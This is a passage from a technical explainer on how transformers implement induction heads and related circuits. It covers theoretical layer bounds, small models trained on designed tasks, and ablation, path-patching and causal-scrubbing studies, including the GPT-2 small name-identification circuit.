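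Suppose a one-layer transformer solves this task. At the last position, each head computes a weighted average of values from all positions. The query comes from a question mark, which both people know. The key and value at any other position depend only on the token there and where it is, so Alice can add up the terms for her own positions without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight, rounded to a few times $p$ bits. Bob adds his own terms and finishes the computation. Alice has sent at most $C \cdot hmp$ bits, for some constant $C$, and the message must contain at least $k$ bits, so

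$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The argument holds whatever functions the model uses to compute its queries, keys, values and final output, so it still applies if the model has an MLP after the attention layer or a different position encoding. It assumes that precision is limited and that the model computes each key and value from one position alone. According to *The Transformer Cookbook*, similar arguments show that a small single layer cannot recognise correctly nested brackets, the task on which Friedman and colleagues trained their two-layer models.

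However, the bound is too weak to explain why ordinary one-layer models fail. Twelve heads of 64 dimensions at 16 bits can carry 12,288 bits, so the proof rules out a model of that size only for texts longer than about 24,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each of Alice's tokens could carry almost 16 bits instead of one. That would lower the threshold, but not below about 1,500 tokens. But Olsson and colleagues saw little in-context learning in one-layer models even within the first 500 tokens. Below the threshold, the proof does not rule out a model that packs the whole text into one vector and decodes it with an arbitrary function. An attention-only model has only a linear map to decode the vector, so it may be unable to do this for reasons the proof does not cover.

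### Smeared keys

The assumption that each key depends on a single position is also the one that matters most in practice, because a small change to the architecture removes it. In the experiment with blended keys, Olsson and colleagues gave each head $h$ a learned number $\alpha^h$ and replaced its keys with

$$\sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They call these smeared keys. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is close to 0, the key at each position is the one that belongs to the preceding token. In A B C A, the key at B then comes from A, so a match strength of 5 again puts 0.98 of the attention on B, but with one layer and no record block. A comparison that needs K-composition in a standard model has become an ordinary attention score.

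The lower bound no longer applies because Alice can't add up her terms without knowing where Bob put the question mark. The key at each of her positions now depends partly on Bob's token just before it.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, made this precise for a version that mixes values as well as keys with those of the preceding position. They proved that, assuming unlimited precision, one such head exactly reproduces a soft induction head with half the width of the two-layer construction. They acknowledge that this comparison does not prove that standard attention needs the extra width, since a narrower two-layer construction might exist.

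The number of layers therefore matters only because a standard transformer moves information between positions once per layer. Induction needs information about the preceding token to reach a position before the model computes the key there. A forum post, *1 layer induction heads and some research*, tested this by running two heads in sequence inside what its author calls a single layer, so that one could read the other's output. These heads formed an induction head, while two heads running in parallel never got above an induction score of about 0.06. Each training sequence repeated one block of tokens, and a reader objected that a model could predict the sequences from the block's length alone. The parallel heads did learn a rough version of this shortcut. In the sequential model, however, corrupting the keys did more damage than corrupting the queries or values, as expected under K-composition.

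### Matching longer patterns

An induction head that matches only one token retrieves many false matches in ordinary text, where common words recur in unrelated phrases. Matching several tokens is more selective but requires more information about each position. Wang and colleagues proved that two layers without MLPs can do this if the first layer has several heads. These heads fetch the tokens one step back, two steps back and so on, and the second layer compares the whole group with the latest tokens. This construction needs more heads for longer patterns.

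Adding MLPs allows a more flexible comparison, such as matching words with related meanings. The first-layer MLP computes a set of features for each pattern, and the dot product in the second layer combines them into a similarity score. The guarantee is weaker because the error bound grows with the length of the text unless the MLP also gets wider.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with MLPs and one head per layer can exactly match patterns of any length $k$. Earlier constructions needed a third layer or $k$ heads. The proof covers Markov chains of order $k$, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. The model has to find every earlier place where those $k$ tokens occurred and calculate how often each token came next.

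The new construction stores a whole pattern, including its order, in one vector. At position $n$, the first-layer head attends to the preceding $k$ tokens with weights in proportion to powers of three, which gives

$$v_n \propto \sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i\, e_{x_{n-i}},$$

where $x_{n-i}$ is the token $i$ places back. The key in the second layer comes from $v_n$. The query needs a similar vector for the last $k$ tokens of the text, including the current one. The MLP makes it by removing the oldest token from the stored pattern and adding the current token. It can identify the oldest token because that token alone has over two thirds of the weight. The second-layer head then attends where the two vectors point in the same direction.

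For $k = 2$, suppose the text ends in A B. The query gives A three times the weight of B. The vector stored just after an earlier A B has the same proportions, so its cosine similarity with the query is 1. The similarity is 0.6 just after B A, where the order is wrong, and 0.9 just after A C, because the newest token has the least weight. For an exact match to get 50 times the attention of A C, the match strength must be about 39. For five different tokens, a pattern that differs only in the newest one has a similarity of 0.9999, and the required strength is about 29,000. This is why the construction needs more bits of precision as $k$ grows.

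The model is minimal in layers and heads, but its parameter count grows with the square of the vocabulary size and would exceed 800 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It also depends on the MLP and layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues left out of their analysis. Looking only at the heads would show one attending to recent tokens and another to matching patterns, but not how the model makes the query that connects them.

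### Chains of lookups

Longer patterns make a single lookup more selective. A different extension uses the result of one lookup to begin the next. Earlier in the same year as their one-layer proof, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task with $k$ such steps. Their example is the string

b a e b c a b e b d e a.

The last "a" before the final one is in sixth place, and "b" follows it. For two lookups, the model starts again from that "b" in seventh place, finds the previous "b" in fourth place, and returns the "c" that follows it.

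Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ lookups, with one head per layer and an embedding dimension that does not grow with $k$. The first two layers give every position a pointer to the result of one lookup. In the next layer, each position follows its pointer and copies the pointer stored there, which gives the result of two lookups. Each further layer doubles the number of lookups in the same way. Following a pointer uses Q-composition, as in the pointer arithmetic seen in GPT-2, and copying the stored pointer uses V-composition.

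It is less certain whether fewer layers could work. Sanford and colleagues showed that networks of computers exchanging limited messages can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. Many researchers believe, though no one has proved, that such networks need about $\log N$ rounds to distinguish one ring of $N$ connected points from two separate rings of half the size. If they are right, transformers of limited width need depth of order $\log k$ to follow chains of $k$ lookups. This result applies only when $k$ grows as a power of the text's length, so it does not establish that two lookups need a third layer.

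Training results fit the construction closely. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on 100-letter strings from a four-letter alphabet. Four-layer models did well on up to 4 lookups, five-layer models on up to 8, and six-layer models on up to 16. The models' attention patterns also resembled the intermediate steps of the construction.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first lower bound for decoders with several layers that relies on no unproven conjecture. (A decoder is a transformer in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions, as in current language models.) Their task is to apply $L$ functions in sequence:

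$$i_1 = f_1(w_1), \quad i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1), \quad \ldots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L-1}).$$

A decoder with $L+1$ layers can do this task with very few parameters, but one with $L$ layers must grow in size as a power of the text's length. Doubling does not help here because the functions come before the inputs $w_1, \ldots, w_L$, and every step needs one of those inputs. Earlier positions cannot attend to the inputs, so they cannot compute parts of the chain in advance. If every position could attend to the whole text, about $\log L$ layers would be enough. A one-layer decoder can also do the task if it writes out the intermediate results.

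The bound proves that depth matters, but only for texts longer than any that could exist. It rules out an $L$-layer model when the product of its heads, dimensions per head and bits of precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers this limit is $n^{1/256}$, or about 1.06 for a text of a million tokens. Ruling out a two-layer model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions at 16 bits would require a text of more than $10^{1000}$ tokens.

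*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) later used the communication model that Chen and colleagues introduced, in which several players exchange limited messages and each round stands for one layer. It applies the model to a related task called iterated index, and notes that any unconditional bound on communication in the model also gives a bound on the width of transformers with a fixed number of layers.

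### From possible weights to trained ones

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* acknowledges this about its own result. Its proof about training covers only patterns of one token in a reduced model. Training there adjusts the position weights and then a single number for the match strength, and everything else is already close to its best setting. There is some evidence that training can succeed beyond the cases the proof covers. When the researchers trained a two-layer model on chains of order 3, its first head attended to the three preceding tokens with more weight on the older ones, much as in the construction.

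Other models have not learned a solution that their architecture allows. A forum post, *using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution*, examined a one-layer model with smeared keys, which could in principle have performed induction. On the post's synthetic task, the model instead learned to copy the letter five places back and to avoid repeating the last few letters. A model can also need more layers to learn a task than to perform it. In one set of attention-only models, a four-layer model learned a task that a three-layer model did not, although the circuit seemed to need only three layers. Three-layer models with MLPs also learned the task.

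The minimum number of layers also depends on the task. Two layers are enough for induction, one was enough for Adhikari's symbolic task, and the known construction for sixteen lookups uses six. The minimum for induction doesn't determine how a larger model will do it. The hand-built version needs one previous-token head, but the experiment on Pythia 1B stopped the model from continuing repeated sequences by removing eight.

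## Small models trained on designed tasks

Proofs about possible weights don't establish which weights training will find. To study this, researchers train small models on tasks they design. They choose how many symbols the task has, what counts as a right answer and how many heads the model has, so they can change one of these while keeping the others fixed. This is rarely possible with natural text, because changing one property of a corpus usually changes several others.

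Small models also let researchers intervene while a model is learning. Induction heads appear at about the time in-context learning suddenly improves, and Barez and colleagues list this coincidence among the evidence that the heads are responsible. But it doesn't show which part of the circuit sets the timing, or whether a model needs all the induction heads it forms. Answering those questions requires intervening in many training runs. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, did this on a 2018 laptop, where an ordinary run took about seven minutes.

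### A task that requires induction

Their models were two-layer attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. After A 0 B 1 A, for example, the right answer is 0. The characters came from a set of 50 and the labels from a set of five. The researchers reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the model could not learn a fixed label for each character. It had to find the earlier copy of the character and repeat the label that followed.

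At first, accuracy stayed at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the model had learned to divide its prediction between the two labels in the sequence, but not to choose between them. Then the loss, or prediction error, dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The model also did well on 100 characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training, so it had not simply memorised the 78,400 training sequences.

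### More induction heads than the task needs

All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. With only the strongest one active, the fully trained model was still 98% accurate. With only that one removed, it was also about 98% accurate, because the other seven together could replace it. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. A researcher who removed heads one at a time might conclude that most of them did nothing, although the model was 75% accurate when one of the weaker heads was the only one active.

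Singh and colleagues then trained new models with only one second-layer head active from the start. They tried this with each of the eight heads, and every model learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than a model with all eight. One induction head is therefore enough for this task, and the others speed up learning. Removing heads from a finished model could not have shown what it would have learned without them.

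Another possibility is that later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but the evidence was mixed. Two later heads were especially good at copying the labels that the strongest head copied worst. But the other heads also tended to do worse than usual on the sequences that the strongest head got wrong, perhaps because those sequences were harder.

The heads did not form neat pairs either. Three first-layer heads attended to the preceding token. The strongest induction head could use any of the three, and one of the three supplied several induction heads. The other five first-layer heads turned out to matter in a different way. Singh and colleagues removed each group's output while restoring either the second layer's normal attention patterns or its normal values, with these effects on accuracy:

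| First-layer heads removed | Second-layer patterns restored | Second-layer values restored |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| Other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads matter because they affect where the second layer attends, and the other five because they affect what it copies, which is V-composition. Elhage and colleagues found that V-composition contributed little in their two-layer model trained on text, so the designed task produced induction heads but not the same balance between kinds of composition.

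### Why the loss drops suddenly

To find out what causes the sudden drop, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They held chosen activations at ideal values throughout training, so the model only had to learn the rest.

A small calculation shows the reasoning. They used three vectors that a system must learn together, but single numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

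$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc),$$

and changes $b$ and $c$ in the same way. If all three start at 0.01, the initial rate is only about 0.0001, because improving $a$ hardly helps while $b$ and $c$ are close to zero. It takes about 98 units of time for $a$ to reach 0.5, and most of that time looks like a plateau. If we clamp $c$ at 1, it takes about 4 units. If we clamp both $b$ and $c$, it takes 0.7, and the loss falls smoothly from the start. A plateau followed by a drop is therefore a sign that several parts are still waiting for one another.

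Singh and colleagues applied this test to a model with one active induction head, clamping different parts of the circuit:

| Part made perfect from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a sudden drop |
| A first-layer head's attention to the preceding token | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Plateau, then a drop lasting less than 40% as long |
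| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about a quarter as long |
| The first layer's work and copying | Close to a smooth fall |
| The induction head's attention pattern | Smooth fall |

They concluded that three parts interact. The first layer must fetch the preceding token, the induction head must match its query to the right key, and its OV circuit must copy the label. Earlier work had focused on fetching and matching, and often assumed that copying was easy to learn. The main results held for five sets of starting weights. The division into exactly three parts is a little less certain, because clamping the first layer also made the rest of the task easier by keeping the fetched token separate from the original one, whereas an ordinary model adds them together.

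By contrast, when the researchers took saved checkpoints from a normal run and made the induction head's attention perfect in each, copying still seemed to improve suddenly. In a normal run, training does little to improve copying while the head's attention is poor, so when one part improves depends on the others.

Clamping also separated the data's effects on matching and copying. Using more characters delayed only matching, and using more labels delayed only copying, but either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models. This is reasonable, but they tested at most a few dozen labels in laptop-scale experiments, not vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens.

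In a side experiment, instead of clamping activations, they copied a trained first layer into a new model and trained only the second layer. The new model learned much faster when the copied layer came from a model with the same starting weights than from one with different starting weights. Both copied layers could perform the required computation, but they wrote their results in different directions of the residual stream. Two models can therefore have the same circuit without having interchangeable heads.

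### Induction reduced to three numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* mathematically analyzes a similar task, with $N$ pairs of items and labels instead of two. The model has two layers with one head each. To make the model tractable, the researchers keep each layer's output in a separate block of the residual stream, much as the induction head built by hand does. If each item is a vector of $D$ numbers, the model has $28D^2$ parameters, or about 115,000 when $D$ is 64.

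The paper proves that 19 numbers are enough to describe all these weights at every stage of training. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each step uses the average over all possible data, and that the data favour no particular direction. Rotating every item vector then leaves the task unchanged, so training treats all directions alike. Each block of a weight matrix therefore either stays at zero or becomes a multiple of the identity matrix or of a fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's.

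In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and each one corresponds to a step of induction:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose fetched item matches it.
- $\gamma$ makes the model output the label that the second head found.

When the researchers let the model learn only these three, the loss followed almost the same course and fell slightly sooner.

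A second proof, for the model with three numbers, shows that they always emerge in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. The time to emerge grows in proportion to $N$ for $\gamma$ and to $N^2$ for $\beta$ and $\alpha$. For long sequences, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes an induction head take about four times as long to form.

Attention to the preceding token develops last, even though the rest of the circuit depends on it. An untrained first-layer head spreads its attention evenly, so each label already receives a weak signal from the item before it. The output weight $\gamma$ can grow first because even an average of the whole sequence contains some of the right answer. Next, $\beta$ grows by using the weak signal. Once both have grown, better attention in the first layer helps a great deal, and $\alpha$ grows quickly.

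This fits what Singh and colleagues saw. Their model's 50% plateau looks like the stage when a model can output labels from the sequence but can't yet select the correct one. The theory may also explain why clamping attention to the preceding token changed so little. With only two pairs, a head that spreads its attention evenly already gives a half or a quarter of it to the preceding character, so the trace of that character is not very faint. A longer sequence would be a better test of the clamp.

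The proof about timing needs further assumptions, including that all input vectors are at right angles and that the answer always lies in the last pair. It also covers a model with only one possible induction circuit, whereas in a model with three layers of one head each, any two heads could form the circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) varied the starting weights of such a three-layer model and found that they influenced which two heads formed it. The rule that the two heads with the largest starting weights form the circuit did not fully explain the results.

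### Two small solutions to the name task

Induction requires two layers in a standard transformer, so small and large models share at least that constraint. Adhikari's symbolic name task has no such constraint, which makes it a better test of whether larger models use the smallest solution.

The model receives three names and must output the one that appears only once. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John", and after "John Mary John" it is "Mary". Because the names are always in the same positions, a model can add the first two names and subtract the third. In the first example, John + Mary − Mary leaves John. A model can do this without any head reading another head's output.

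Adhikari's one-layer model with two heads learned something close to this. One head attended about equally to the first two names and copied both. The other wrote roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one, so adding the two outputs cancelled the incorrect name and strengthened the correct one. The second head also added some of both names, so the two roles were not completely separate. With only one head, the model split its prediction equally between the two names. A two-head model trained without position information reached only about 70% accuracy.

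The two-headed model's perfect score does not show that it learned a rule that applies to new cases, because every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, leaving none for testing. Its method also depends on fixed positions. GPT-2 small can't rely on subtracting whatever is in third place, because names can appear almost anywhere in English sentences.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which reached similar accuracy but did use composition. He tested each kind of composition by subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, values or keys. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. A model that couldn't identify the repeated name would still be right about half the time, so the larger drops suggest that the subtraction pushed the second head toward wrong answers rather than only removing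 information. These drops are good evidence that the second head read the first head's output, but a poor measure of how much information it got from that output.

Both models have two heads and solve the same task, but the heads compose in only one model. Which model is smallest depends on whether we count layers or heads, so the task may not have a single minimal solution. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that families of larger, pretrained models also differ in the main attention patterns they use for name identification and several other multi-step tasks. So even if a tiny model matched GPT-2 small, it might not match other models close to GPT-2 small in size.

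### Ruling letters out

A designed task can also produce circuits that would be little use on ordinary text. In the repeated-letter experiment, attention-only models with one or two layers learned to continue a random block of six letters that appeared four times. An induction head alone could predict every letter after the first block, but some heads attended to the last few letters and lowered the probability of repeating them. The experimenter called these anti-induction heads and saw them most clearly in the one-layer model with smeared keys.

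The experimenter's explanation was that the models had four heads but at most six letters to choose from in each sequence. For a model that is guessing, ruling out three of six letters doubles the chance of each remaining letter, while ruling out three of 50,000 tokens raises the chance of each remaining token by less than a hundredth of a percent. This is a plausible reason to expect fewer such heads in language models, but the experimenter did not test it by varying the number of letters.

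Reading the weights did make it possible to predict correctly that the models would do badly on sequences such as AABBCC, because they suppressed immediate repetition. Their average loss on such sequences was 2.31, compared with 1.24 on random sequences for the one-layer model and 1.40 for the two-layer model.

Singh and colleagues used the name "anti-induction head" for a different mechanism. Their head attends to the wrong label, and the model copies both labels in the sequence and then subtracts the wrong one. This sometimes arose when there were only two possible labels. With more labels, it did not arise naturally, but they could induce it by clamping a head's attention to the wrong label. In both experiments, the models worked by elimination when there were few possible answers.

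The repeated-letter models also show that a test set can miss large differences between models. The experimenter gave them two different blocks in a row, which never happened in training, and measured the loss for each block coming next. The two-layer model gave the first block a much higher probability, with a loss of 0.73 for repeating it and 6.42 for repeating the second. The one-layer model with smeared keys gave the second block a slightly higher probability, with losses of 0.99 for the first and 0.73 for the second. Their scores on ordinary test sequences had shown little sign of this difference.

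### Accurate models with unexpected attention patterns

Attention patterns have been a fairly good guide to what a small model is doing in the examples so far, but Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that they can be a poor guide, even on a task with a well-known algorithm. The task is to complete sequences of nested brackets. The expected solution is close to the one Friedman and colleagues found, in which the second layer attends to the most recent unclosed bracket.

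Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head and an MLP in each layer, using two types of bracket nested up to four deep. The models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not have the expected attention pattern. The patterns also varied widely between models that differed only in their starting weights. The sum of squared differences between two patterns, averaged over 40 sets of starting weights, was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns.

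Their theory explains how so many patterns can work. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it no longer affects what should come next, so its two contributions to the second layer's output should cancel:

$$a_{\text{open}}\, v_{\text{open}} + a_{\text{close}}\, v_{\text{close}} = 0,$$

where $a$ is the attention weight before normalisation and $v$ is the value vector, leaving out the part that layer normalisation removes. Without this cancellation, a long enough run of closed pairs would drown out the brackets that still matter. Under the assumptions of the proof, any model that is right for sequences of every length must satisfy this condition.

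Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every position the same weight. In the sequence "( [ ]", if the value for the closing square bracket is the negative of the value for the opening one, the two cancel and leave only the round bracket. An MLP can then predict ")" as the closing bracket needed. Wen and colleagues forced models to attend equally to every position, and these models still reached over 99% accuracy.

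In the expected solution, information about nesting depth from the first layer determines where the second layer attends, which requires Q- and K-composition. With equal attention, the same information reaches the second layer only through its values. A researcher looking for composition in the attention pattern would therefore miss it, even though the second layer depends completely on the first. However, the proof relies on a powerful MLP to interpret the result, so attention-only models may have less freedom.

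Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about weights. They prove that deleting weights from a sufficiently large random transformer can make it approximate either of two quite different models, with any one chosen matrix identical in both pruned versions. A single matrix can therefore be uninformative, but the proof doesn't show that this is usually the case in ordinarily trained models.

When they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth, the variation between attention patterns fell from over 2 to 0.24. Among models with such a first layer, those that came closer to satisfying the cancellation condition also did better on sequences about 16 times longer than those in training. Adding a penalty that encouraged cancellation improved their accuracy further. The cancellation condition, which depends on several components together, was therefore informative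 even though the appearance of a single component was not. They do not claim that small models are impossible to understand.

### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

Li and colleagues also studied brackets but reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained models to classify sequences of round brackets as valid or invalid. In training, every valid sequence was correctly nested and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting. Sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not correctly nested, show which rule a model learned.

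The researchers trained 270 models with one to three layers, varying the number of heads, the starting weights, the order of the data and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar data, but they fell into distinct groups on the new sequences. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. Some counted, and others judged a new sequence only by whether its first bracket was an opening one. They didn't use that shortcut on familiar data. Models with two or three layers could learn either counting or nesting.

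The researchers then looked for heads whose attention on familiar sequences followed nesting depth. These heads never appeared in the first layer, which is expected if they need an earlier layer to compute depth. Models with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new sequences, both among two-layer models and among three-layer models.

To test whether these heads were responsible, Li and colleagues replaced every attention pattern in a model with equal attention. This made models worse at applying the nesting rule if they had heads that attended most to places where more brackets had closed than opened. It made models better at applying the rule if they had heads that switched between such places and the rest of the sequence, depending on how the sequence ended, so these models' original attention had been making them worse at it. Because the test changed all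 the heads at once, it doesn't show which head caused the effect.

The same change lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.5% on average. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that models can handle brackets with equal attention, which Li and colleagues cite as a reason for their test. The two papers' main results are also compatible. Wen and colleagues show that a pattern need not reveal how a model works, while Li and colleagues show that patterns and rules tend to occur together across many models. A pattern can help identify the rule a model follows without causing the model to follow it, and without appearing in every model that does.

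If patterns vary almost at random between models that behave alike, then a single pattern is weak evidence about the model it comes from. Li and colleagues could tell which patterns were informative because they had many models and could test each model on new data. Nobody has hundreds of independently trained copies of a large language model on which to do the same.

### From designed tasks to text

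Singh and colleagues changed only the number of labels, so they could identify it as the cause of slower copying. Adhikari's one-layer model solved its task, which shows that the task did not require composition. But we can't predict from either result what a model will learn from text. Predicting text takes many skills at once, the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and words seldom appear in fixed positions. Each of these differences can favour a different solution, so researchers have to look for the circuit again in models trained on text.

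Researchers often test for induction heads with repeated random tokens, which are themselves a designed task. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that a head's behaviour on such sequences is weak evidence of its general role. It argues that explaining a head deep inside a model with 10 billion parameters from this test alone is too optimistic. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, however, tested on web text four OLMoE heads that the researchers had identified with synthetic sequences. Where induction would give the right token, removing these heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. So these heads do perform induction on real text, though they may also have other roles.

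The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found has a counterpart in language models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tracked several induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model while changing its training data. Some heads grew stronger or weaker more readily than others, but all still acted as induction heads.

In larger models, the heads' roles may be less settled. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that models with about a billion parameters could still do induction throughout later training, but the heads responsible changed. In OLMoE, removing the heads that mattered early lowered accuracy on synthetic sequences by 10.3 percentage points when induction first formed, but by only 4.0 at the end of training. For heads that joined later, the drop grew from 1.7 points to 4.3. A model trained only to match characters with labels has no other task for its heads to perform,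 so an experiment like Singh and colleagues' would be unlikely to reveal such a change.

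## Removing and replacing head outputs

Researchers often use ablation to test whether a model depends on a head, removing the head and measuring how much the predictions suffer. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a few induction heads from the open models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, to close to random guessing. The models needed those heads, but removing them can't show which other heads they worked with, or how. To study composition, researchers have to interfere with the connection between two heads.

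### Patching a single path

Removing a head means replacing its output. The simplest replacement is zero, but later layers may rely on the head's average output, so zeroing it can cause damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, which deletes whatever varies between the texts and keeps whatever they share. Patching, also called resample ablation, uses the head's output from one other text.

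Researchers also choose which parts of the model receive the replacement. In the earlier notation, a second-layer head reads $x + u$, where $u$ is what a first-layer head wrote. Let $u'$ be what the first-layer head writes on a different text. To test for K-composition alone, we give $u'$ to the second head's keys and leave its queries and values as they were:

$$q_i = W_Q(x_i + u_i), \qquad k_j = W_K(x_j + u'_j), \qquad v_j = W_V(x_j + u_j).$$

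Any change in the prediction must then come through the keys. Moving the replacement to the queries tests Q-composition, and moving it to the values tests V-composition.

On A B C A, the hand-built induction head puts 0.98 of its attention on B, because the record stored at B is A. On C B C A, the record at B would be C. If we patch the previous-token head's output from C B C A into the induction head's keys on A B C A, no record matches and each position gets 0.25 of the attention. A fills two of the four positions, so the model now predicts A instead of B. The two heads compose only through the keys. Patching the same output into the induction head's queries or values changes nothing, because those use only the token block.

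### Removing the virtual heads from a two-layer model

Virtual attention heads are harder to remove because they appear only when we multiply out the equations, and no single activation in the model corresponds to one. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all of them at once by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the residual stream.
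3. Run it with the saved patterns again, adding the outputs saved in step 2. Save the outputs that the heads compute this time.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3.

In step 2, only the direct path from the embedding reaches the logits. Step 3 adds the paths through a single head, using head outputs computed from the embeddings alone. Step 4 restores the full model by using second-layer outputs computed from the first layer's outputs as well as the embeddings. With 12 heads in each layer, the three runs include 1, 25 and 169 paths. The 144 virtual heads together account for the difference in loss between steps 3 and 4, which was small. A deeper model needs one more run for each extra layer, even though the number of paths multiplies.

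The procedure measures only V-composition, because every run reuses attention patterns from the intact model. In step 2, an induction head receives only embeddings as input, but it still attends to the right token because its pattern was computed in step 1, when the previous-token head was working. The benefit of K-composition therefore counts as part of the induction head's own contribution. Elhage and colleagues emphasise this limit and say that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition.

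### Testing the standard account of induction

In the standard account, an induction head gets its keys from a previous-token head and its queries and values straight from the token embeddings. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads*, tested how much of the heads' behavior this account explains. Causal scrubbing starts with a claim about which inputs to each part of a model matter, then replaces all the other inputs with values from an unrelated text. If the claim is right, the model's predictions should not get worse.

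One causal scrubbing experiment used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of which were induction heads. It measured the loss only after tokens for which induction usually predicts better than bigram statistics. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss at 0.160, and 0% if the loss rises to 0.213.

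The standard account scored 35%. Chan and colleagues then refined it in five steps. The table shows the scores for scrubbing the inputs to the queries, keys and values, both separately and all three together.

| What the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head for keys, embeddings for the rest | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
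| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, allowing for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The low score for queries suggests a lot of Q-composition, but much of it carries no information between positions. First-layer heads often attend to the current token. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the second layer learns to read the changed version. Three first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Since a first-layer head reads only embeddings, attending to a copy gives the same output as attending to the token itself.

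Other refinements do use information from elsewhere. Using the last three tokens lets the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. The previous-token head also often attends to a different token in some contexts, for example after "a" or "an" and at full stops.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation, because a hypothesis that every input matters would score 100% and explain nothing. Chan and colleagues preferred the 86% version to the 91% version because it makes more specific claims about what the heads do. When they told some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads about the experiment, those researchers guessed the 35% roughly correctly. The standard account was a deliberate simplification. It identifies the right connection between the heads, but even in a two-layer model with no MLPs, it leaves out most of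 what the induction heads use. Similarly, when Elhage and colleagues corrected an error in their weight measurements, they found that two of their induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name, here "Mary", a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong one's, averages 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

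The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. In several classes, a few heads perform their class's function less cleanly than the others.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
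| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | "to" | second "John" | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence |
| Name movers | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | "to" | varies | Do little unless the name movers are missing |

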